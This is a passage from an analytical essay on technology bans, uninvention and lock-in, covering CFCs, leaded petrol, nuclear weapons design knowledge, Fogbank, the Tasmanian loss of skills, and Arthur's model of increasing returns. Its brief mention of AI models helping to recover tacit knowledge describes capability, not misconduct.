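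The discovery led the Chinese government to crack down on production, according to Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise*. Between 2018 and 2019, global CFC-11 emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes, to 52,000. Some emissions continued because CFC-11 still leaks from products made long ago, and the illegal production added to the amount stored in products. Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, estimate that in 2019 eastern China held up to 112,000 tonnes more of the chemical than before 2013. They nevertheless think the world has avoided any long delay in the ozone layer's recovery.

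The episode counts both for and against bans. Decades of prohibition had not removed the ability to make CFC-11 or the profit in selling it, but making it in quantity eventually raises its concentration in the air, which scientists on the other side of the world can measure. However, *Expanding the Watch* (Dulguerov, Kaveri and Moreno Valero, 2026) reports that the monitoring network was too sparse to locate the sources of unexpected emissions, which is why governments have since begun to expand it. The paper also describes a similar discrepancy that remains unexplained. HFC-23 is a powerful greenhouse gas that escapes when factories make a common refrigerant. Measurements put its 2023 emissions at about 14,200 tonnes, but known sources account for at most 3,700 tonnes.

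People could keep using refrigerators because manufacturers switched mainly to two related groups of chemicals, HCFCs and HFCs. HFCs do not destroy ozone but do warm the climate, so governments added them to the treaty in 2016.

Undoing the damage takes much longer than ending production. The WMO expects the ozone layer to return to its 1980s level by the middle of the century, and researchers expect the hole over Antarctica to close by the 2070s. Recovery is uneven from year to year. ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that the 2026 hole reached 10.5 million square miles because the winds that isolate the polar air were unusually strong. The hole could have been one to two million square miles larger if the air had contained as much ozone-depleting material as it did in 2000.

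### Leaded petrol and nuclear power

Leaded petrol took longer to disappear, although doctors had warned about it from the start. Early car engines suffered from "knocking", in which part of the fuel ignites at the wrong moment, and refiners added a lead compound to prevent it. Reviewing a book by Vaclav Smil in *Exercising caution in the face of techno-optimism*, Rao (2024) describes this solution as one that proved to be wrong because lead is poisonous.

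The United States began phasing out leaded petrol in the 1970s. Carmakers started fitting catalytic converters to meet new pollution rules. Lead ruins these converters, so filling stations had to offer unleaded petrol. The country banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021, a century after engineers at General Motors discovered the additive. Drivers lost almost nothing, since refiners had other ways to prevent knocking. Many small aircraft still burn leaded fuel because a replacement that suits every engine has been slower to arrive.

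Germany gave up nuclear power, which was harder to replace. In 2011, after the accident at Fukushima in Japan, its government decided to close all the country's nuclear power stations, and the last three reactors shut down in April 2023. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a list compiled by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, includes this decision along with earlier cases. A Californian utility cancelled its planned reactor at Bodega Bay in 1964, and Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987. The list attributes such outcomes to political decisions, local protests that grew into national movements, and accidents that served as warnings.

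AI Impacts estimates that the countries concerned gave up between $1 billion and $10 billion a year, along with 1,000 to 10,000 lives. The deaths presumably come from air pollution, since coal and gas power stations generated some of the electricity instead. If the estimate is even roughly right, these countries turned down a technology that would have saved them money and lives.

Other countries have since reversed, or moved to reverse, their policies against nuclear power. In May 2025, Belgium's parliament repealed a 2003 law to phase it out. In August 2025, the Swiss government proposed lifting a ban on new reactors that voters had approved in 2017. The national bans also did not shrink the industry worldwide. When Kelly wrote his book, nuclear electricity generation was growing by 2 percent a year, and he used this as evidence that a technology banned in one place will thrive in another.

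### Technologies stopped before wide use

Governments have sometimes banned a technology before people came to depend on it. Sandberg describes three examples.

In October 1995 states adopted a protocol against blinding laser weapons, which took effect in July 1998. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it the first ban on a weapon of military interest before its use in battle since the ban on exploding bullets in 1868. The protocol has wide support, and few armies seem to want such weapons. But developers have built lasers that dazzle people or blind sensors, which may partly get around the protocol.

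A 1977 convention prohibits hostile changes to the weather or environment if their effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe. The United States had tried to make rain during the Vietnam War by cloud seeding, in which aircraft scatter particles that help raindrops form. The results were unreliable, and armies still have no useful way to control the weather. The convention may have discouraged research, but the states that signed it gave up little military capability.

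Human reproductive cloning looked much closer after researchers in Scotland cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996. Most countries condemned or banned it. Sandberg thinks the restriction succeeded simply because few people want to clone themselves. Infertile couples, the most obvious customers, usually have other options.

All three bans have held so far, but none required anyone to stop using something that worked well and that many people wanted. The bans are therefore better evidence that governments can act early than that they can give up a technology when doing so requires great sacrifice.

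### Inventions that nobody built

Kelly left out technologies that people had merely ignored, and governments rarely need to ban a project they abandon early. Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, searched for such cases and described them in *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the legal site Verfassungsblog. His list of delayed, unbuilt and abandoned technologies is far longer than Kelly's list of bans. In a separate comment, Maas estimated that it had about 160 candidates, though he said many needed further study.

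The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned weapons that would have scattered radioactive dust. Most states that started or considered a nuclear weapons programme gave it up. Harmless technologies have also gone unused. For centuries, investors in England did not build mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

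Maas argues that people underestimate restraint because unbuilt machines leave so little trace. Histories give cancelled weapons much less attention than weapons that were built. When people do remember a cancelled project, they tend to assume that it would never have worked.

Sometimes, however, that assumption is correct. Maas attributes the decline of the electric car in the early twentieth century to a preference for petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring, but the electric car's short range also gave buyers a practical reason to choose petrol. He also lists a 250-year ban on firearms in Japan, but the work of Enomoto and other historians contradicts this. The length of his list is therefore weak evidence until someone checks the individual cases, though it does show that Kelly's total of 40 depends heavily on what one counts.

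AI Impacts applies a stricter test in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for cases in which someone could have gained a great deal from a technology but held back out of concern for harm to others. This excludes projects that simply cost too much. The group has investigated three cases and listed about a dozen more as plausible. Besides nuclear power, the three include geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. The group estimates that geoengineering would be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century, but opposition from scientists and environmental groups has held back the experiments needed before it could be used. The estimates are rough, and a benefit that nobody has yet obtained is particularly hard to value. Still, if even a small part of the estimated benefit is real, people have resisted a large temptation for decades.

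Maas doesn't think that these precedents transfer easily to AI. He finds that restraint was easier when a project took years to complete, offered no profit along the way and belonged to a single institution. But AI companies can sell each model while they work on the next.

### When bans work

Sandberg compares successful and unsuccessful bans and finds three conditions that favour success:

- The technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, or its use is obvious.
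- Few people want it.
- A single authority makes the decision and enforces it.

Bans tend to fail when people can make the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, when they have strong reasons to want it, and when many regulators, makers or customers are involved. In the 1990s the US government tried to limit the export of strong encryption, but software crosses borders too easily for the limits to work. Recreational drugs meet all three conditions, and decades of enforcement have not prevented their widespread use.

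The table applies the conditions to the main cases. Several entries are matters of judgment.

| Case | Hard to hide? | Few people want it? | Single authority? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Yes | Yes, once substitutes existed | No | Almost complete phase-out, with some cheating |
| Leaded petrol | Yes | Yes, once substitutes existed | Only within each country | Gone from road fuel since 2021 |
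| German nuclear power | Yes | No | Yes | Last reactors closed in 2023 |
| Blinding lasers | No | Yes | No | No wide use; dazzling lasers exist |
| Military weather control | Partly | Yes, because it was unreliable | No | No useful weapon developed |
| Human reproductive cloning | No | Yes | No | Ban has held |
| Guns in Edo Japan | No | No | Partly; lords applied the rules differently | Restricted, but still common |
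| Crossbows, 1139 | No | No | No | Ban ignored |
| Margarine in Canada | Partly | No | Yes | Banned from 1886, legal again in 1949 |
| Strong encryption, 1990s | No | No | No | Export controls largely failed |
| Recreational drugs | No | No | No | Widespread use despite bans |
| Fertiliser in Sri Lanka | Yes | No | Yes | Ban lifted within seven months |

Low demand is the factor most closely linked to a ban's success. Every ban in the table on something few people wanted has held, at least mostly. Visible infrastructure and a single authority were not enough in Sri Lanka, where the government could stop fertiliser at the ports but farmers still needed it. These two conditions are not always necessary either, since the bans on cloning and blinding lasers have held without them.

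Sandberg derived the conditions partly from the bans he examined, so their fit with those bans is weak evidence for them. He did not examine the bans on CFCs, leaded petrol, German reactors or Sri Lankan fertiliser, which therefore provide a fairer test. The conditions fit these cases reasonably well, although the CFC treaty succeeded even though a great many governments were involved.

Demand is also hard to judge separately from the ban. Few scientists try to clone people, but this may be partly because trying would end their careers. Sandberg notes that bans affect research and commerce more readily than the technologies themselves, since researchers want funding and businesses fear lawsuits. A ban can therefore reduce the demand that would otherwise have defeated it. This effect can also do harm, as when the prohibition of recreational drugs drastically reduced scientific research on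 them while criminals kept inventing new ones.

None of the bans he examined prevented every violation. That may not matter much for CFCs, because a few thousand tonnes of illegal gas delay the ozone layer's recovery only slightly. But if a single user of a banned technology could cause a catastrophe, even one violation could be too many.

### Giving up a technology without a substitute

In *Ratcheting Up Autonomy*, Kelly writes that societies have almost never given up a working technology without replacing it with something superior. Three of his four exceptions, including an ancient Greek astronomical calculator, are cases of forgotten skill or knowledge. The fourth, Japan's guns, would be the only deliberate case, but the Japanese did not give them up.

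The table contains no clear exception either. Refrigerators now use other chemicals, cars run on unleaded petrol, and Germany gets its electricity from other sources. Blinding lasers, weather control and human cloning were never in regular use. Sri Lanka is the only case where a government withdrew a technology that people depended on even though there was no adequate substitute, and its ban soon collapsed.

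But societies sometimes accept a substitute that isn't superior, contrary to Kelly's rule. AI Impacts estimates that countries lost money and lives by turning away from nuclear power. Its third case is vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to find out quickly whether a vaccine works. Since 1974, when a US law established ethics boards to review medical research, concern for volunteers has made such trials hard to run. Researchers instead vaccinate people and wait for some to catch the disease naturally. AI Impacts estimates that this restraint led to the loss of 100,000 to 1 million lives and at least $1 trillion during the COVID-19 pandemic.

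The figure is uncertain, because a challenge trial in young, healthy volunteers may not show how well a vaccine protects old people. The restraint was also incomplete, since British researchers deliberately infected volunteers with the virus in 2021. Even so, medical researchers mostly used a slower method for decades when a faster one was available. One reason may be that the harm from delay was easy to overlook. A volunteer who dies in a trial can be identified, and the family can sue, but nobody can identify the patients an earlier vaccine would have saved. Sri Lanka's farmers, by contrast, could see their losses in their own fields within one season.

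## Can the knowledge of how to make something disappear?

Most of Kevin Kelly's examples of technologies that people gave up without a better replacement are technologies they forgot how to make. Uninvention is harder to reverse than a ban, which a government can lift in a day. Whether uninvention can happen in a society whose libraries hold the designs depends on how much of the skill is tacit knowledge.

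### What laser builders could not learn from paper

Most people who can ride a bicycle could not write instructions that would teach a beginner to ride one. The chemist Michael Polanyi, who introduced the idea of tacit knowledge in the mid-twentieth century, wrote that "we can know more than we can tell."

The sociologist Harry Collins looked for tacit knowledge in physics by following one device from laboratory to laboratory. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) describes the device, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure when nobody else had got beyond about half that. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in 1968 and announced it two years later. The laser was not large, and its equipment cost only £500 to £2,000. Anyone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days.

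In 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. He interviewed people at all of them, and later at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and there was plenty to read. The successful groups had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had a member who had spent time at one. Two groups had asked someone who knew all the particulars but had never built one, and both had failed.

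Physics Today's *Q&A* with Collins gives an example of what a visitor to a successful laboratory could learn. A circuit diagram shows which parts to connect but not where to put them. A builder with only the diagram would naturally stand the capacitor, a heavy part that stores electric charge, on the bench. The wire to the upper electrode would then be too long for the laser to work. A visitor would have seen a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode.

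Even the experts didn't know everything that mattered. One had four conflicting theories of how the laser worked. They could therefore leave out something essential or insist on something unnecessary. One source laboratory gave others the impression that they had to machine the electrodes very precisely, which a British group found too difficult. But another British group filed its electrodes roughly into shape, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

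Some of the missing knowledge could have been written down. The laboratories were competing, and many scientists answered visitors' questions without volunteering anything more. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always shows that its authors have done something, but never gives readers enough information to do it themselves. We can't fully tell from the study which knowledge people were unable to write down and which they chose to withhold. Better documents could preserve the knowledge they withheld. One later article did give scale drawings, photographs and part numbers, but an American team trying to follow it began by telephoning the authors.

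Collins also accepts that someone could reinvent the laser without help. A British and a French laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians, with a more advanced version. His study shows that copying a device is harder than it looks, but it doesn't show that a lost device would stay lost.

### The case for uninventing the bomb

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that nuclear weapons, the standard example of something the world cannot forget, could in a qualified sense be uninvented. This would happen, they argued, if design work stopped and the designers had no successors to teach. A country that wanted the weapons later would then have to repeat much of the original work. MacKenzie suggests in *Knowing Machines*, a collection that includes a version of the study, that a gap of about two generations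 might be enough.

The two sociologists interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of the US weapons laboratories about unclassified matters. The laboratories had computer programs of up to a million lines for predicting how a design would perform, but the designers insisted that the programs could not replace judgement. A prediction counted as "pretty good" if the energy measured in a test explosion came within 25 percent of it. New designers needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer tried and failed to put the whole craft into a secret textbook. By one estimate, the country had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty.

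Many of these witnesses opposed a ban on nuclear testing, and their case was stronger if judgement came from tests. But MacKenzie points out that the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge. Nor did the laboratories' computing specialists, who had more reason than anyone to trust the programs.

History provides a second line of evidence. During the Second World War, the physicist Eugene Wigner advised a friend not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy once the nuclear material was available. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, thought about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems. By 1945 Los Alamos had some 3,000 technical staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had not foreseen.

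Two countries then tried to copy the result. The Soviet Union had documents from the American project but none of its people. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs passed on a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design. Stalin gave the Soviet project top priority, yet it took four years, slightly longer than the American one. When its scientific leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people, officials wondered why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number.

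Britain had documents and more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, and the scientists wrote down what they remembered. The British project still took five years and ended with a different design from the one it had set out to copy. In 1944 officials had planned an atomic research establishment with fewer than 400 staff. By the start of 1952 the atomic programme employed more than 5,000 people, not counting industrial workers.

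These figures overstate how much missing skill mattered. Both countries also had to build an industry to produce the nuclear material, and MacKenzie concedes that nobody can tell how long the design work alone would have taken. Livermore, the second US weapons laboratory, did not have to produce its own material and could read everything Los Alamos had written, yet its first two tests failed. Inexperience may explain the failures, but so may ambition, because Livermore had deliberately tried something new. The first tests by other countries, on the other hand, all seem to have succeeded, so outsiders could evidently acquire the skill with effort.

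MacKenzie gives further reasons for caution. Everyone now knows that the weapons work, so anyone starting a later project would know its goal was possible. The nuclear power industry and some conventional military work keep related skills alive. And every well-documented programme treated its first bomb as a step towards an advanced arsenal, which a less ambitious group would not need. MacKenzie and Spinardi admitted in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article for the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima, that people prepared to take short cuts might put together a crude device "reasonably quickly".

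This is a large concession, since a crude device could still destroy much of a city. Uninvention in their sense would therefore not remove the danger, and they want strict control of nuclear material to accompany it. MacKenzie compares the loss of skill to friction, which slows rearmament and gives other countries time to notice. Dennis reaches much the same conclusion in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal. A weapons programme without tacit knowledge would probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but it would not stop.

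### Is the knowledge lost, or does it change form?

Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, replied that uninvention is less likely than this argument suggests. Knowledge of nuclear weapons is spread across many specialities, not confined to a few dozen designers, and it tends to change form instead of vanishing.

Knowledge can change form, as it did after the US stopped nuclear testing in 1992. Weapon designers used to learn from test explosions. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, their confidence now comes from consistent results across laboratory experiments and supercomputer programs, and from agreement among themselves.

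It is hard to say whether today's weapons designers know as much as their predecessors, because designers also used nuclear tests to check their knowledge. The United States had stopped testing once before, for three years from 1958. A veteran of that period told MacKenzie that designers began to believe their calculations, and that the young ones "really believe them if the old timers have left". A laboratory that has stopped testing could lose some of its skill without noticing. Sims may be right that the knowledge has changed form, but only a test would show whether all of it survived.

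His point about specialities is only partly reassuring. When knowledge is scattered, one group's retirement does not destroy it all, but if a product needs every speciality, losing any one of them can stop production.

Ritchie (2023) takes this wider view in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, arguing that an arsenal lasts only if politicians fund it, factories replace ageing parts, and laboratories recruit and train staff. He describes the whole as a system of materials, skills, institutions and shared meanings, such as the belief that nuclear weapons keep a country safe. Lasting disarmament would dismantle this system.

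Drawing on research into how technologies decline, Ritchie distinguishes weak decline from strong decline. In weak decline, people stop making or using a technology, but its elements still exist and someone can reconnect them fairly easily. In strong decline, the elements themselves have decayed. The materials are gone, the people who had the skill have left, or the law forbids some essential part. Bringing the technology back is still possible but very difficult.

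The United States started down this path in the 1990s without having decided to disarm. The collapse of the Soviet Union had removed the main reason for the arsenal. Senior officials lost interest, officers saw fewer prospects in nuclear careers, and the laboratories lost experienced staff. Critics called this "structural disarmament". The government then acted to reverse the process before weak decline became strong. Evidently, a system can decay through neglect and still be repaired if its owner wants it.

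Ritchie does not think any process can guarantee that disarmament is permanent. A state determined to rearm, whatever the time and cost, would probably succeed. By Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's standard, even thorough disarmament would therefore not be practically irreversible. Disarmament would also be easier to reverse in a country with nuclear power stations, so making it as permanent as possible would mean restricting or closing them. This lends some support to von Neumann's argument that societies cannot abandon one technology while leaving related ones untouched.

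### Fogbank

The decline of the 1990s left the United States with little knowledge of how to make a secret material code-named Fogbank, which is used in the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles. The country made Fogbank in the 1980s, closed the production facilities in the 1990s and later dismantled them, except for a small pilot plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76 and needed more of the material. It had kept few records of the production process, and almost everyone who knew it had retired or left.

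The official account is *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO reports that the NNSA recognised the danger from the start. The agency planned to open a new plant early enough to allow two years of practice, to relearn the process in the pilot plant in the meantime, and to consider a substitute.

The new plant opened about a year late. Work at the pilot plant ran short of money after 2003, because other warheads had priority. The agency put off work on the substitute, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident that it could do so again. In March 2007 it discovered problems in the final batches, and an emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to solve them in time. The first refurbished warhead, due in September 2007, was ready in September 2008.

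GAO puts the cost of the problems at $69 million:

| Purpose | Cost |
|---|---|
| Solving the production problems | $22 million |
| Developing a substitute | $23 million |
| Keeping the warhead assembly plant on standby | $24 million |

The last item partly paid for technicians to stay in practice while they had no warheads to assemble. The NNSA had already lost another skill by letting it lapse.

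In a 2009 account quoted in The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, the Los Alamos laboratory said that most of the people involved in the original production "were no longer available", so their successors had to reconstruct the process from historical records. According to the same account, the old process had depended on an impurity that nobody knew was important, and the modern process removed it. Even good records might therefore not have been enough, and the retired workers could not have warned their successors about the impurity.

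Some journalists saw the episode as a sign that the United States was losing its technical expertise. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a group that favours reducing nuclear arsenals, replied that GAO had described terrible management, not a lack of expertise. GAO's account supports both readings. The knowledge was lost, but it might have been recovered on time with better management.

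The loss was temporary. In answers published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the NNSA said that it had solved all the problems and that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old. The $69 million was a small part of the cost of the refurbishment programme, which the agency's estimates had put at between $2.1 billion and $6.2 billion. Forgetting caused a year's delay for a rich government that still had a pilot plant, some records and a strong wish to succeed. A poorer organisation, or one that had waited another forty years, might have found it much harder.

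### Tasmania and the arithmetic of forgetting

The NNSA could at least tell that it had forgotten something, whereas a small society without written records may lose a skill so gradually over many generations that nobody notices.

Tasmania is the most debated case. Rising seas cut it off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the island had perhaps 4,000 people, and they used far fewer kinds of tools than Aboriginal people on the mainland. They had no bone tools and no fish hooks, and they did not eat scaly fish. Yet the archaeologist Rhys Jones found from excavated remains that their ancestors had made bone tools and eaten fish. Both practices had disappeared from the record by about 3,000 years ago.

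The anthropologist Joseph Henrich offered an explanation in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). In his model, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most fall short, but a few surpass their teacher through luck or a useful mistake, and the best of them teaches the next generation. A larger group has more learners, so it is more likely to produce an exceptional one.

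The average change in skill from one generation to the next is

−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

Here *N* is the number of learners and ln is the natural logarithm. The typical learner falls short of the teacher by α, which is large for skills that are hard to copy. β measures how widely the results spread around that typical level. The constant 0.577 comes from the lopsided, bell-like curve that Henrich assumed for the results.

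In the formula, an average learner ends up below the teacher by α − 0.577β, and the best of *N* learners is expected to exceed the average by β ln *N*. Skill accumulates if the second amount is larger than the first and declines if it is smaller.

Skill holds steady when ln *N* = α/β − 0.577. For a skill with α/β = 7, this gives ln *N* = 6.423, so *N* is about 615. A group of 100 would lose skill by about 1.8β in each generation, while a group of 10,000 would gain about 2.8β. The threshold rises steeply for skills that are harder to copy:

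| α/β | Smallest group that keeps the skill |
|---|---|
| 5 | about 83 |
| 7 | about 615 |
| 9 | about 4,550 |
| 11 | about 33,600 |

On this account, 4,000 Tasmanians could keep any skill with a ratio below about 8.9. They would gradually lose harder skills that their ancestors could keep while in contact with the mainland. This could happen without anyone being careless or less intelligent. The simplest skills would survive, which fits with Tasmanians continuing to make stone tools and wooden spears.

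The anthropologist Dwight Read disputed both the model and the case in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006). He argued that the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools depends on the environment and on how people get their food, rather than on population size. People whose food supply is risky need elaborate equipment, while people who can gather shellfish or hunt seals may not. On this view, the Tasmanians' tools were adequate for Tasmania, and dropping the others was sensible. If Read is right, the Tasmanians stopped using much of the supposedly lost technology because they no longer needed it.

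Vaesen, Collard and colleagues argued more broadly in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016) that models of this type link population to skill only under implausible conditions, and that their predictions conflict with evidence from archaeology and living societies. The models depend especially on the assumption that everyone copies the most skilled person. If children learn mainly from their parents, an exceptional toolmaker has little influence outside one family, and group size matters much less.

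Henrich and his colleagues defended the approach, and the dispute is not settled. Nobody has measured α and β for a Tasmanian skill, so the figures in the table illustrate the mechanism but do not test it. In the model, a skill can survive without writing if it has enough learners, who have access to someone good and lose little in copying. The fifty American bomb designers would do badly under the model, since fifty learners can keep only skills with a ratio below about 4.5. But they also had drawings, machines and computers, which the model leaves out.

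### What records, machines and AI models preserve

In the model's terms, a good record reduces α, because a learner can go back to it instead of relying on a teacher's memory. Workers at Rocky Flats, a closed plant that made plutonium parts for warheads, documented every process in detail. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) reports that these records still guide its decisions decades later. The contrast with Fogbank suggests that organisations often lose knowledge they could have written down.

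Skill can also be built into equipment. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a way of copying DNA. In its early days, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers later built a machine that did the skilled work, so users now need only learn to run it. The retirement of the original experts then hardly matters, as long as somebody still makes the machines.

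However, equipment can't always replace skilled people. Iraq's nuclear programme acquired advanced equipment and computer programs from Western companies before 1991. MacKenzie reports that it still had not produced a weapon when the Gulf War ended the programme, partly because it lacked skilled staff. Another obstacle was an Israeli air raid in 1981, which destroyed the reactor the programme may have been relying on.

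Unlike records or machines, AI models can answer a learner's questions. The American team telephoned the laser article's authors because it needed answers that the article did not give. A model that has learned from thousands of articles, manuals and discussions can often supply such answers, and can suggest why an attempt has failed. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting and colleagues, 2025) gave an early sign of this. It tested practical laboratory knowledge that textbooks tend to omit. Expert virologists scored an average of 22 percent on questions chosen to match their own specialities, while the best AI model at the time scored 44 percent.

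Answering questions is easier than doing the work, and a model cannot recall what nobody recorded, such as the importance of Fogbank's impurity. But it can help people rediscover such things. Tacit knowledge protects against the return of a technology only because reinvention is slow and expensive, and a machine that proposes experiments and interprets the results makes it faster and cheaper. A model is also a file, so it can be copied to the next generation without loss, which would make α zero in Henrich's formula.

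AI could nevertheless make people forget skills faster. If machines take over a craft, fewer people will learn it, and those who do will get less practice. The skill would survive in the machines after the last human expert had retired. Nobody would notice the loss while the machines were running, but people who later decided to switch them off would first have to relearn the craft, perhaps from those same machines.

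## Why is a widely used technology so hard to roll back?

A society that badly wants a skill can usually keep or recover it, so a widely used technology is seldom forgotten. Anyone who wants it gone has to get people to give it up. Some explanations of why this is hard concern existing users, and apply mainly to withdrawing a technology. Others concern rivals who fear falling behind, and also apply to stopping its development.

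### A worked example of lock-in

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) set out the standard model of lock-in. In the model, two technologies do the same job, and people arrive one at a time, choose one and keep it. Each technology becomes more attractive as more people use it, perhaps because its makers learn from experience. Compatibility can have the same effect. *Path Dependence*, an entry in an encyclopedia of economic history, gives the example of railway track, where a gauge is worth more to a railway if more of the connecting lines use it.

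A person who chooses a technology that already has *n* users gets

*a* + *s*·*n*

Here *a* is what the technology would be worth to that person if nobody else used it, and *s* is the value each existing user adds.

Take someone who values A at 4 and B at 10, with *s* = 0.1. If both technologies have the same number of users, this person chooses B. A lead of 6/0.1, or 60, users for A would offset the difference of 6, so the person chooses A once its lead exceeds 60, even though they value B more.

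Suppose that half of all newcomers have these tastes, that the other half value A at 10 and B at 4, and that they arrive in random order. At first everyone follows their own taste, so A's lead goes up or down by one at random with each arrival. Eventually one technology gets more than 60 users ahead, and from then on every newcomer chooses it. This takes 61², or about 3,700, arrivals on average. Either technology could win, and nobody could predict which from people's tastes alone.

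Suppose a regulator wants people to go back to B when A leads by 200. To someone who started out preferring B, A is now worth 0.1 × 200 − 6 = 14 more than B, so a tax on A of less than 14 changes nobody's choice. A tax just above 14 moves that person to B, but not people who preferred A all along, for whom A is worth 26 more. Only a tax above 26 sends every newcomer to B. After 140 of them, A's lead is down to 60, and below that point people who prefer B choose it without a tax.

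This is why Arthur concluded that standard taxes and subsidies do not easily change a locked-in market. In an earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), he wrote that a large enough subsidy can swing the whole market and drive out the dominant technology. A regulator can therefore reverse this kind of lock-in in practice, but the tax required rises while the regulator waits. Each newcomer who chooses A adds 0.1 to it, so another 1,000 of them would raise it from 14 to 114.

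The result depends on benefits that keep growing with use. Arthur points out that hydroelectric power becomes more expensive as it spreads, because engineers use the best dam sites first. If the benefits level off, two technologies can share a market indefinitely. Two kinds of cotton-spinning machine coexisted until the 1920s because one was more efficient and the other could handle a wider range of cotton.

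### How often does lock-in do harm?

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, the economists Liebowitz and Margolis accept that small early events can decide which technology wins, but they doubt that this often leaves people with the wrong one.

An early choice may last for decades without doing harm, or it may turn out badly even though it was sensible given what anyone knew at the time. Liebowitz and Margolis call a bad outcome a market failure only if it was avoidable, meaning that someone knew, or could have found out, that a feasible alternative was better. They consider the conditions for such a failure "very restrictive". Buyers must know little beyond their own immediate payoff, and anyone who knows better must fail to profit from that knowledge.

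The owner of a better technology could, for instance, subsidise the first users and recover the money from later ones. Liebowitz and Margolis illustrate this with another of Arthur's examples, in which one option starts out worse but improves faster. They calculate that, with 100 expected users, the owner of the faster-improving option could afford to spend up to 2,090 on attracting early users, compared with 1,450 for the owner of the other option.

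Liebowitz and Margolis's main historical case is the home video recorder. Sony began selling its Betamax in April 1975, with tapes that lasted one hour, and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. The rival VHS format used a larger cassette. RCA launched a four-hour VHS machine in the summer of 1977, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax in the United States despite Sony's early lead. Liebowitz and Margolis found the two formats nearly identical except in playing time, which buyers cared about, although people often cite VHS as an inferior product that won by luck. A two-year lead in a new market is small, though, compared with the century that petrol cars have had.

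In a later survey, Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) concluded that claims of harmful lock-in had no empirical support in private markets, but that less was known about other settings.

The objection is a strong defence of markets, but it gives little reason to think a technology can be reversed. Liebowitz and Margolis agree that people often make choices they later regret and find costly to change. Those are the cases that matter here, because a society usually wants to withdraw a technology after learning something new about it. The remedy they describe also works only if someone can charge for the improvement. Nobody could easily charge the public for keeping lead out of the air the way an owner can charge buyers for a longer tape.

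### Momentum in large systems

Arthur's newcomers each choose for themselves, but a household cannot choose the voltage of its electricity. The historian Thomas Hughes studied technologies like electricity supply, in which power stations, cables, companies, laws and training all have to fit together. He described a mature system as having "momentum". Sovacool, Lovell and Ting (2018) explain in *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline* that this momentum comes from businesses, government agencies, professional societies and universities as well as machines. People in these organisations have careers and investments that depend on the system continuing in the same direction. Hughes thought only something as large as a war could disrupt such a system.

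Hughes did not think that technology develops by itself. In *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (Hughes, 1991), he compared the electricity supplies of Chicago and London in the early twentieth century. Chicago had a single, cheap system with a few large power stations. Greater London had 65 utilities, which together used 10 frequencies and 24 distribution voltages. A Londoner might use three different kinds of electricity to make toast, light an office and read at home. British engineers were as good as American ones and could buy the same equipment. The difference came from Parliament, which since 1882 had passed laws confining electricity companies to local government boundaries so that parishes and counties could control them.

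If laws help to hold a system in place, legislators can loosen it, and some very large systems have in fact declined. Sovacool and colleagues give these examples:

- **French railways** carried more than 70 percent of the country's land freight in the 1920s and less than 40 percent by the 1970s, while the share that went by road rose from about 10 percent to more than half.
- **American electric streetcars** ran in nearly every town of more than 10,000 people by the First World War. Unlicensed petrol taxis then took up to half of some companies' passengers, and private cars later did more lasting damage.
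- **British coal mines** produced 44 million tons in 1995 and 9 million in 2015, at the end of a decline that had begun in the 1930s.

A system with momentum can evidently still decline. But these declines took decades, and in each case another system took over the work. The cars and lorries that displaced French trains and American streetcars now have momentum too.

### Kelly's four reasons

In *Ratcheting Up Autonomy*, the essay on The Technium where he tells the story of Japan's guns, Kevin Kelly offers four reasons why technology as a whole so rarely retreats.

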